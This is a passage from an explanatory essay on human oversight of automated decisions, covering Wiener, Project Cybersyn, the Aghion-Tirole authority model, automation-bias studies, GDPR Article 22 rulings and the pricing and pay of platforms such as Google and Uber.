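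The machines were crude in 1950, but that offers less reassurance as they improve. Wiener's point about their users doesn't depend on the machines being crude. By Ashby's reasoning, it becomes more pressing with better machines, because a better regulator gives more power to whoever sets its target. Wiener also complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", meaning judgment about what their purposes should be. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and cared about its mechanism but not the music.

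### Machines that outrun correction

By the end of the 1950s, programs could learn to beat their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used this to argue against the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He argued that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but that this doesn't help if they understand it only after it has finished its task.

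The argument rests on feedback. People correct a machine by watching what it does and responding, so they need timely information as well as a switch. Wiener compared people without that information to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their limbs. In another example, a factory owner programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible. He could switch it off on any day, but he learns too late that he should have stopped six months earlier. At an invented rate of 10,000 bottles a day, he has about 1.8 million he can't sell.

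Revocability therefore depends on speed as well as on legal rights. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He saw the same trouble wherever two controllers work at very different speeds, whichever of them is the faster. (He also worried that people would not bother to check, and in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* he put the danger down to "intellectual laziness".)

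### Project Cybersyn

Lloyd (2019), in *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, says cybernetics produced satellites and telephone switching systems but few if any useful developments in social organisation. The best-known attempt to apply it to social organisation began in Chile in 1971.

President Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising industry and had no quick way to find out what its factories were doing. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency CORFO, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. Beer came to Santiago that November. The historian Eden Medina tells the story in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), and Beer gave his own account in the second edition of *Brain of the Firm* (1981).

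Chile had few computers, so the team relied on telex machines, which send typed messages over a wire. An earlier government had bought several hundred and left them unused. Every working day, factories were to send a handful of figures to Santiago, where staff would enter them into a mainframe computer.

Beer wanted to describe very different factories in the same terms, so he used ratios. Suppose a mill spins 60 tonnes of yarn, could spin 80 with its present equipment, and could spin 100 if the managers removed a bottleneck. Its "productivity" is 60/80, or 0.75, and its "latency" is 80/100, or 0.8. Multiplying them gives its "performance", 0.6.

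A program called Cyberstride then filtered the figures, using a statistical forecasting method to estimate whether a new reading was ordinary fluctuation, a single odd value, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. Managers would hear only about changes that seemed to matter. In Ashby's terms, the filter reduced the variety that reached them, so that they wouldn't have the same problem as the general with his ten signallers.

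The rule for passing alerts upward was the most political part of the design. An alert went first to the factory's manager, who had a set time to deal with it. If the figure was still abnormal after that, the alert went to the committee for that branch of industry, and then, if necessary, to higher levels of CORFO and the government. Suppose the mill's performance drops to 0.45. If the cause is a broken machine, the manager repairs it and his superiors hear nothing. If he can't get cotton, the textile committee learns of the problem and may be able to find some.

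The software gave no orders, and managers, committees and ministers made the decisions. When a Chilean manager ran out of time to solve a problem, it went to another person. In the second year of the taxi example, by contrast, the computer's fare applied if the driver did not respond within ten seconds.

The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and threatened supplies of food and fuel. The government set up a command centre in the presidential palace and used the telex lines to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks were available. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, later told Medina that the network had helped the government bring supplies to Santiago using only about 200 trucks. The strike ended in early November, after Allende had brought military officers into the cabinet. The episode is good evidence that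 fast communication helps in a crisis, but it tells us very little about regulating an economy by computer, because the government used telex to exchange messages, without the statistical filter or the rule for alerts.

Most of the system remained unfinished. The team built a prototype operations room with seven swivel chairs, buttons in the armrests and screens on the walls, but officials never used it regularly. A program for simulating the economy was still experimental. By May 1973 the project included, at least partly, about a quarter of the nationalised companies, which earned about half of the sector's revenue. Information could also arrive late. In a 2014 *New Yorker* essay, Evgeny Morozov describes a cement factory manager who foresaw a coal shortage and went to the mine to sort it out. Several days later, he received a notice from Cybersyn about the shortage. The military coup of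 11 September 1973 ended the project.

Critics called the Chilean project technocratic. In January 1973 the British newspaper the *Observer* reported that Chile was using a computer system to control its economy. The next month Joseph Hanlon wrote in *New Scientist* that if the project succeeded, Beer would have created one of the most powerful weapons in history. Beer replied in a lecture, "Fanfare for Effective Freedom", that the design protected the freedom of the factories, because higher levels would intervene only when lower ones couldn't cope. He argued that a factory might fail without any central help but couldn't adapt under constant supervision. He also wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories. By Beer's account, when he sketched the system for Allende, he expected the president to recognise himself in the top box, but Allende said it stood for the people.

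Medina's research partly supports the critics. Engineers generally built the models with managers, and few workers took part. The promise of local freedom also depended on a rule that officials could have changed. With the same telex machines and much the same software, they could have given managers no time to fix problems themselves, or demanded to see every reading. In April 1973 Beer warned his colleagues that the tools could become instruments of oppression if the government adopted them without the changes in organisation. His warning was close to Wiener's reply to Dubarle. The coup came too soon to show whether the rule protecting local freedom would have lasted.

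### When people and software form one machine

The telex network needed people at both ends, and Wiener would have counted them as parts of the machine. He wrote that anything people use as a part of a machine is in fact a part of it, including the people in armies, government offices and corporations. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) develops a similar idea, defining a social machine as one in which people and technical artefacts interact to perform a task that no single part could easily do alone. Assembly lines and Wikipedia are examples. The people needn't know what they are contributing to. According to the paper, 5,000 players of one online guessing game could label more than 400 million images in a month simply by playing.

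Cristianini and Scantamburlo call a social machine autonomous when it pursues its own goal and adapts to its surroundings, and no participant can determine what the whole does. A typical assembly line isn't autonomous because it can't respond to change without new instructions. YouTube's recommendation system qualifies because viewers choose videos for their own reasons, and their choices help the system pursue a goal, such as more clicks, that none of them shares. Wikipedia is somewhere in between, since its editors debate and revise the rules they follow.

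Cybersyn wasn't autonomous in this sense, because people decided how to respond to its alerts. Markets are harder to classify. Cristianini and Scantamburlo suggest markets may belong with machines whose overall behaviour emerges from what participants do for their own ends. But if Hayek was right that a market has no purpose of its own, it lacks the goal an autonomous machine must have, even though no trader controls it.

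An owner can still control a machine that its participants cannot. Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue that whoever sets the rule for calculating scores and rewards can steer the people in the database. One of their examples is a local experiment in the Chinese county of Suining, where each citizen started with 1,000 points. Citizens lost 50 points for a drunk driving conviction, and those with the top grade had preferential access to jobs. Residents could protect their scores by not driving drunk, but they could not decide what the scores measured. Officials could, and they dropped the grades after criticism in the state media.

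Control can still become harder to recover as such a system grows. Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe a "gravitational pull", in which each person who joins a scoring system puts those who stay out at a greater disadvantage. Suppose a landlord has ten applicants for a flat. If one offers a trust score, the other nine lose little by having none, but once nine offer scores, the tenth looks suspicious. She may then join a system she dislikes, even though nobody ordered her to, and her joining makes it harder for the next applicant to refuse.

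## When does delegating a decision hand over the power to decide?

A landlord who looks at trust scores keeps the right to choose his tenants. But if he always lets the flat to the applicant with the highest score, the company that calculates the scores in effect chooses for him, although it has no right to and may not know his flat exists.

In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), the American political scientist Herbert Simon wrote that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another person's decision guide him "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision". This definition depends on what the follower does and not on anyone's rank, so a superior can also accept a subordinate's authority. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon gave the example of an executive who asks his secretary about filing cabinets and accepts her recommendation without reviewing its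 merits. The executive accepts her authority on that subject, even though he could dismiss her.

Simon added that people accept authority only within limits, which he called the zone of acceptance. (He took the idea from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management.) A taxi driver may charge whatever fare her screen shows between 10 and 40 dollars, but stop and think if it shows 400. This protects her passengers from absurd fares but not from a program that adds 5% to every trip, since no single fare would look wrong.

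### The right to decide and control over decisions

Simon's executive could have examined the cabinets himself. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled mathematically when a person in his position would do so. They distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions), and argue that information largely determines who has real authority.

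In the model, a principal, such as a chief executive, hires an agent, such as a division manager, to look into possible projects and recommend one. Both can investigate what the projects are worth, which takes effort. The principal finds out with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*; otherwise, they learn nothing. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, the principal accepts the agent's recommendation, because she might pick something worse by herself. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

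Suppose a bank gives a loan supervisor a program that recommends a decision on each application, and the program has good grounds for 90% of its recommendations, so *e* = 0.9. A proper check takes the supervisor 12 minutes, so she can do 40 in an eight-hour day. *E* is then 0.8 if 50 applications arrive each day, and 0.1 if 400 arrive.

| | 50 files a day | 400 files a day |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor is informed and decides | 40 (80%) | 40 (10%) |
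| Only the program is informed, and its choice prevails | 9 (18%) | 324 (81%) |
| Neither is informed | 1 (2%) | 36 (9%) |

The supervisor's rights and the program are the same on both days, and only her workload has changed. Aghion and Tirole treat overload as one common way for a boss to lose real authority, and urgency as another, because it leaves no time to investigate.

The bank might go further and give the program the final say. According to Aghion and Tirole, formal authority makes a difference only when both sides are informed, since otherwise the informed side prevails anyway. The supervisor and the program are both informed in *E* × *e* of the files, or 36 a day under either workload. That is 72% of the files on the quiet day and 9% on the busy one. Once 400 files a day are arriving, the larger caseload has already moved most of the power to the program without any formal transfer,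 and abolishing the supervisor's right to overrule it would change at most 9% of its decisions.

How much the bank should worry about unchecked recommendations depends on how often the program recommends what an informed supervisor would. If they agree on three files in four, the supervisor would have rejected 81 of the 324 recommendations that went unchecked on the busy day.

Checking also becomes less worthwhile as a program improves. Suppose the right decision on a file earns the bank 100 dollars and a wrong one earns nothing. Without a check, the supervisor can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 100, or 67.50 dollars, so checking adds 32.50. If the program were informed only half the time, checking would add 62.50. A supervisor who reads fewer files after an upgrade may therefore be using her time sensibly, though Wiener blamed intellectual laziness when people failed to check machines.

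A boss can also let an agent act and reserve the right to step in later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Because reversing a decision is costly, she intervenes only if the mistake would cost more than reversing it. A taxi company that would spend 50,000 dollars on returning to manual fares will keep a program that loses it 20,000 and drop one that loses it 80,000. Its managers can switch off the program in either case, but they have lost practical control over errors that cost less than switching it off.

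### When the agent is a program

Aghion and Tirole modeled human agents, and some of their assumptions fit programs badly. In their model, an agent who has learned nothing prefers to admit it rather than recommend a project, because some of the projects would hurt him too. This is partly why the supervisor's best policy is to accept advice she hasn't read. A bad loan doesn't hurt a program, and unless its designers make it flag doubtful cases, it produces a recommendation for every file. A supervisor who approves whatever she hasn't read will then approve 360 recommendations on the busy day, 36 of them without good grounds.

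Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that whether the program understands a file is independent of whether the supervisor does. But both may well understand ordinary applicants and struggle with the same unusual ones, such as a fisherman whose income arrives in two months of the year. In the extreme case, the program understands every file that the supervisor would. On the quiet day, its choice then prevails in 10% of cases instead of 18%, but the share of files that neither understands rises from 2% to 10%.

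The model also includes a reason for giving people formal authority that doesn't apply to software. An agent whose boss keeps overruling him has less reason to investigate, so giving him the right to decide makes him try harder. Programs don't lose heart. A bank that gives one the final say may save time and wages, but it gains no initiative in return. (The company that sells the program does respond to incentives. If it earned a fee for each approved loan, it would have a reason to make the program generous.)

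### Do people catch wrong advice?

A supervisor who approves 95% of a program's recommendations may be deferring to it, or she may have read the files and agreed. Researchers distinguish the two by giving people wrong advice and seeing whether they follow it.

Early experiments came from aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a program that reported events. They knew the program was imperfect and the gauges were reliable. When the program missed an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the program's recommendation contradicted the gauges, about two-thirds of responses followed the program.

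Expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions from a machine, but only somewhat. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

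More recent studies use language models. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors whose advice had no deliberate errors. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

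Bias in a program's advice may be harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis, because each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates with comparable CVs. They picked candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but when a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. In a similar experiment for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) found that 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory program as one designed to be fair.

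These percentages don't carry over directly to real hospitals and banks. Experimenters plant far more errors than a good program makes, and nobody suffers if a participant gets a case wrong. The first ten suggestions the radiologists saw were also all correct, which gave them some reason to trust the rest. Following a program that is right 99 times in 100 may be sensible, but an overseer is there to catch the one error, and the experiments give little reason to expect that she will notice it.

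### When oversight works

Human oversight has also worked outside the laboratory. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores the risk to children named in calls to a child protection hotline, and staff decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some calls the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even though overriding some scores required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told staff about the fault, but they had heard what the caller said, which was not among the program's inputs, and they could look up the family's records themselves.

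People can overrule good advice as well as bad, so overruling a program isn't valuable in itself. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) and found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A court that measured independence by counting overrides would give high ratings to many judges whose overrides made decisions worse.

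Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a related pattern in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. This makes human oversight difficult to rely on as a long-term policy, because people are most useful as a check on programs that are worse than they are.

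The way AI advice is presented also affects how much people rely on it. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary AI advice with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not eliminate it, and participants liked them least. A company that lets its staff choose the software may therefore end up with a version that does less to make them check the advice.

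### Green's objection to human oversight laws

Many laws rely on officials to use their power to overrule a program when it makes a mistake. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require their involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. An agency can also easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a clerk who clicks "approve".

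He also objects that the policies can make things worse. A human overseer makes a flawed program look safe enough to use, and when it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. On the busy day, the loan supervisor would be answerable for 360 decisions she had no time to read.

Green would require an agency, before adopting a program, to justify using an algorithm for that decision and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the agency's case. Allegheny's hotline might pass such a test, because its staff had information of their own. It is less clear what should happen when a program fails. If officials make even more mistakes without the program, rejecting it also does harm, so an agency would need to compare the two arrangements, including how easily people can contest each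 kind of mistake.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. But the doctors in Pakistan had been taught to be critical, and the errors still lowered their scores, so awareness may not help much without time and independent information.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

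A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

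Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score, and SCHUFA clearly calculated its scores automatically. The effects were significant because, as the German court that referred the case had found, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

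The Court was worried about a gap in the law. If the bank alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ how it had scored her, and the bank couldn't explain it because lenders generally don't have that information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority without the knowledge to use it, and the Court placed the legal duties on SCHUFA, which had real authority.

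As a result, such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies, and the prohibition holds even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. People must also be able, at a minimum, to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

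The test's weak point is that the Court set no threshold for "strongly". A high refusal rate among low-scoring applicants doesn't prove that a bank deferred to the scores, because a bank that read every file and agreed with the scores could refuse just as many as a bank that read none. Better evidence would come from how staff handled files with wrong scores, as in Allegheny, or from how long they spent on each file.

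In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its employees played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) also connects an €825 million fine against Uber with Article 22.

The Court of Justice returned to trade secrets in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract of about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

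### EU law in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The current article begins with a right not to be subject to automated decisions, while the new version would list the conditions under which companies may make them. It would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make that decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

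The member states' first compromise text dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. But a June 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states' governments negotiate, again included the point about contracts, this time in the introductory text that guides how courts read the law. The governments agreed on a negotiating position in October. Talks on the final law can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A joint draft by two of Parliament's committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The original Article 22 and the Court's reading of it were therefore still the law in late 2026.

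Lenders can nearly always use staff to assess loans, so few banks could rely on the contract exception if "necessary" meant that only a computer could do the job. Under a looser reading, many could, and an applicant's main protection would be the right to ask for a person to step in afterwards. How well that right protects the applicant depends on whether the person has time to read the file and has information that the program lacked.

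The Commission proposed a package that would delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. The EU adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026, as the Society for Computers and Law reported in *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

### Tracking and tracing

Giving a person a button may not be enough for control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, but they meant their account to cover other systems too, such as self-driving cars.

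They call one condition tracking. A system satisfies it if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a flood forces people to leave town and the fare program adds its 25% surcharge. If the company's managers believe nobody should pay extra to escape a flood, the program fails to track their reasons, because its formula treats an evacuation like a Friday night. Having a manager watch the fares doesn't fix this unless she can recognise the failure and act in time.

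The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The overworked loan supervisor doesn't meet this condition if she has no idea how the program reaches its recommendations, even though her name is on every approval. Someone on the design team might meet it.

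On this account, having a human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A householder can control a thermostat while she is asleep, because it responds to what she wants and she understands what it does. A clerk can approve every output of a program without controlling it. A practical test for tracking is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the output changes.

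Learned programs are harder to fit into the account. A fare model trained on millions of trips may respond correctly to every emergency in its tests and fail in one nobody thought of. Its designers might know that it can fail but be unable to predict when, and it isn't clear how much understanding tracing requires. Few designers of large models could meet the standard if they had to foresee particular outputs, but almost any designer could meet it if a general warning in the manual were enough.

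Neither condition requires that anyone be able to stop the system. A designer could understand a program perfectly, accept responsibility for it and deliberately make it impossible to switch off. So meaningful human control in this sense doesn't guarantee revocability, and a government that wanted both would have to require each separately.

The conditions also don't settle whose reasons count. In the third year of the taxi example, the formula responds to the company's reasons, and a manager understands it and answers for the results. The program is therefore under meaningful human control on a narrow reading, which counts only the reasons of the people who design and deploy it, even though the driver who wants to charge the nurse 15 dollars still loses a week's work. A broader reading would include the driver's and the nurse's reasons, but someone would then have to decide how to weigh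 them against the company's.

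## Do platforms and pricing programs govern the markets they run?

Thornton and Danaher argue that companies like Uber and Google construct the marketplaces they run, and that pricing there is closer to central planning than to the market Hayek described, although it doesn't quite match either. They disagree with Travis Kalanick, who ran Uber until 2017 and denied that the company decided what a ride costs. "We are not setting the price," he said. "The market is setting the price." If he was right, a driver who thinks a fare is too low has nobody to appeal to, much like Marx's weaver.

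### How Google prices a click

Google auctions the advertising space on its search pages. Each time someone searches for "florist", a program compares the bids of the businesses that want to appear. The highest bidder doesn't always win, because Google also gives each advert a quality score, which depends partly on how likely people are to click on it.

In a simplified version of the auction, the program multiplies each bid by the score. Suppose two florists, Ana and Ben, are bidding. Ana bids 4 dollars a click and has a score of 10, for a total of 40. Ben bids 5 dollars and has a score of 6, for a total of 30. Ana wins and pays the lowest bid that would have tied Ben, which is 30/10, or 3 dollars. (Google adds a cent.) If Google then raises Ben's score to 7 and neither florist changes a bid, Ben's total rises to 35, and Ana still wins but pays 3.50.

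Google has a good reason to use scores, because it earns nothing from an advert that nobody clicks and searchers don't want to see it. Clicks also give information about what people want, much as purchases do in a shop. Thornton and Danaher reply that Google's rankings and policies determine which adverts are on the page before anyone can click. When they wrote, Google banned adverts that appeared to "unfairly capitalise at the expense of others", without making clear what that meant, and kept its list of prohibited keywords secret. By Lazar's definition, a company that sets and enforces such a policy is governing its marketplace.

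In 2008 a Google executive, Omid Kordestani, wrote that the company didn't set prices manually and that advertisers determined them through the auction. Evidence from an American antitrust trial contradicts the second claim. Advertisers influence prices through their bids, but Google controls the formula that turns bids into prices. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had a monopoly in search text adverts and had used adjustments to the auction to raise prices. One adjustment, known as "squashing", raised the runner-up's score so that the winner paid more, as in Ana's case. In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to publicly disclose material changes to its auctions.

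### Who sets the fare?

Uber's surge pricing raises fares when passengers outnumber drivers. Higher fares put some passengers off and draw more drivers to the area, as Hayek's account of prices would predict. Economists employed by Uber defended surge pricing in these terms in 2015.

Thornton and Danaher point out that Uber's fares could rise above the base fare but not fall below it. They cite a 2016 analysis by Cohen and colleagues of 54 million Uber sessions, which noted that the surge multiplier never went below one, even when demand was weak. If the base fare for a trip is 10 dollars, a driver who would take 8 and a passenger who would pay 9 can't agree on a trip.

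The drivers can't adjust fares to reflect what they know, either, but they can refuse trips. A driver who knows that a road is flooded can turn down the trip, and a program can raise fares in places where many drivers refuse. Hayek's tin users also reveal what they know only through what they buy. Thornton and Danaher therefore go too far when they argue that any algorithmic price misses knowledge people can't put into words, on the grounds that a program acts only on data its designers thought to collect. However, a refusal conveys less than a counteroffer would, because it doesn't show whether the driver wanted one dollar more or ten. Drivers may also accept trips they don't want if they think refusing will bring them fewer offers, which makes refusals unreliable information.

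*Will Algorithms Replace the Price System?*, an essay on the website Libertarianism.org, defends Uber by comparing it to newspapers, which pay freelance writers standard rates. Nobody calls this central planning, because the writers can sell their work elsewhere, and many Uber drivers also drive for its rival Lyft. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of central planning, since a supermarket also sets the price of its milk without eliminating the market for milk. But the reply contradicts Kalanick's claim, because it accepts that Uber sets the price and that competition only limits how high or low it can go. The essay also mentions that Uber's staff have occasionally lowered surge prices by hand.

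The comparison with freelancers also has a legal problem. Uber fixed the fares and temporarily logged out drivers who declined too many trips, whereas a newspaper doesn't usually suspend a freelance writer for turning down an article. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court cited the fixed fares and the logouts among its reasons for ruling that Uber's drivers were workers and not independent contractors.

### Drivers' pay under dynamic pricing

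Until 2023, Uber's British fares depended on the time and distance of the trip, and the company kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. It then introduced "dynamic pricing", under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. The app doesn't show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

This makes the comparison with Hayek's market weaker than it was under surge pricing. Suppose on a busy night a passenger pays 30 pounds for a trip that usually costs 20, while the driver is offered the usual 15. The higher fare gives the passenger a reason to take the bus, but the driver has no extra reason to come to work and cannot see from her screen that rides are scarce.

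*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to drivers after the change. European and British law gives everyone a right to the data that platforms hold on them. The researchers, most of them at Oxford, used this right to collect Uber's own records on 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps people obtain such data.

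Uber drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation but before the costs of running a car. These figures include time spent waiting for a trip, as an employment tribunal had said they should. Without waiting time, which is how Uber prefers to count, pay fell only from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the fall therefore came from drivers spending more of their day waiting. Uber pays drivers only from the moment they accept a trip, so their waiting costs it nothing. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

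Uber had told journalists that its share of fares was stable, and the study found that its mean share did stay at 25%. But the median rose to 29%. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It also tended to take larger shares of more expensive trips, so the average of the percentages understates its share of total fares. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 out of £50, or 34%. The researchers estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24.

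They also trained statistical models to predict what a trip would pay. Models trained on trips from 2022 or earlier predicted 2023 pay much less accurately than models had usually predicted pay from one year to the next, but a model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well. Pay still followed a pattern, but the pattern had changed, and much of what drivers had learned about which trips were worth taking became useless. Drivers could learn the new pattern, but that knowledge would also become outdated if Uber changed it again.

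Uber rejected the study, as TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reported. The sample may not represent Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, because the participants volunteered and may have had more complaints than most. Demand and the number of drivers also changed during the period, so Binns and colleagues don't claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay. Their evidence on how Uber divides fares is stronger, because the pricing program directly determines the division.

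The TUC, the British trade union federation, makes the more serious accusation that platforms use dynamic pay to keep testing how little workers will accept. The Oxford study wasn't designed to find out whether Uber does this to individual drivers. Drivers would struggle to check this, because each sees only their own offers.

### Does the program dominate the driver?

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, apply the republican idea of domination to taxi and delivery platforms. They argue that certain algorithms sustain a system in which a company's owners and managers dominate its workers. They can therefore accept most of the objection that a program can't dominate anybody because it is only the managers' instrument.

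The tool still increases managers' power, because it lets a few of them direct a very large workforce without considering each worker individually. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over a system of this kind. *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the authority's finding that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers, some of them permanently, with no human review to catch mistakes. Uber said that it would appeal, that it had abandoned those policies years ago and that people now review such decisions. If so, its managers were able to change the system all along. They had decided to let software suspend drivers, even if they never decided to suspend a particular one.

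A change of ownership would help distinguish the program's power from the managers'. Suppose the 5,000 drivers of a taxi company buy it and keep its fare formula. Each must still charge 20 dollars for the Friday night trip, but together they can now change the formula or replace the managers. If the program itself had been dominating them, the purchase would have made no difference. Christiaens (2024) discusses worker-owned platforms as a way to give workers control over a platform's design, but warns that they face serious obstacles to becoming a realistic alternative to existing companies. A driver who always loses the vote might still feel that little had changed.

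### What the Platform Work Directive requires

Few drivers are likely to own their platform soon, so their protection depends mostly on the law. The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive limits what platforms may leave to software. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision made or supported by an automated system. They can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

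The directive is also meant to prevent the rubber-stamping that Green warned about. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems, give those people the training and authority to override the systems, and not punish them for doing so. Platforms must also evaluate the systems' effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. These requirements are stronger than simply requiring a human in the loop, though the directive sets no minimum number of reviewers or time per case.

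A platform can let a program set every fare if it tells workers which main parameters the program uses and how much each one matters. This disclosure would help drivers understand their pay but wouldn't give them any power over it.

Under a Lithuanian government draft, workers who had no right to negotiate their pay, because an algorithm set it unilaterally, could count as employees, according to ČT24's *Měly by algoritmy určovat mzdy lidí na volné noze?*. The platforms and the economy ministry objected. According to tv3.lt's *Seimas spręs dėl platformų darbuotojų sąlygų ir apsaugos gerinimo*, Parliament then backed wording under which the platform and the worker can agree on a price, and the worker can refuse a job without penalty after seeing the rate, the address and the distance. One opposition member complained that the final version left unclear how the bargaining would work and who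 would settle disputes. A right to negotiate adds little to the right to refuse if a driver can only accept or decline an offer.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reported that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Lithuania passed its law shortly before the deadline by 93 votes to three, but won't impose fines until 2028, according to tv3.lt's *Pavežėjams ir kurjeriams*. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found that eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. The European Commission can take governments that missed the deadline to court, but for now drivers in most of the EU must rely on older laws.

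### High prices without an agreement

A driver can at least identify the company that sets her fare. But when several competing firms use pricing programs, prices can stay high even though no firm controls them and the firms have made no agreement.

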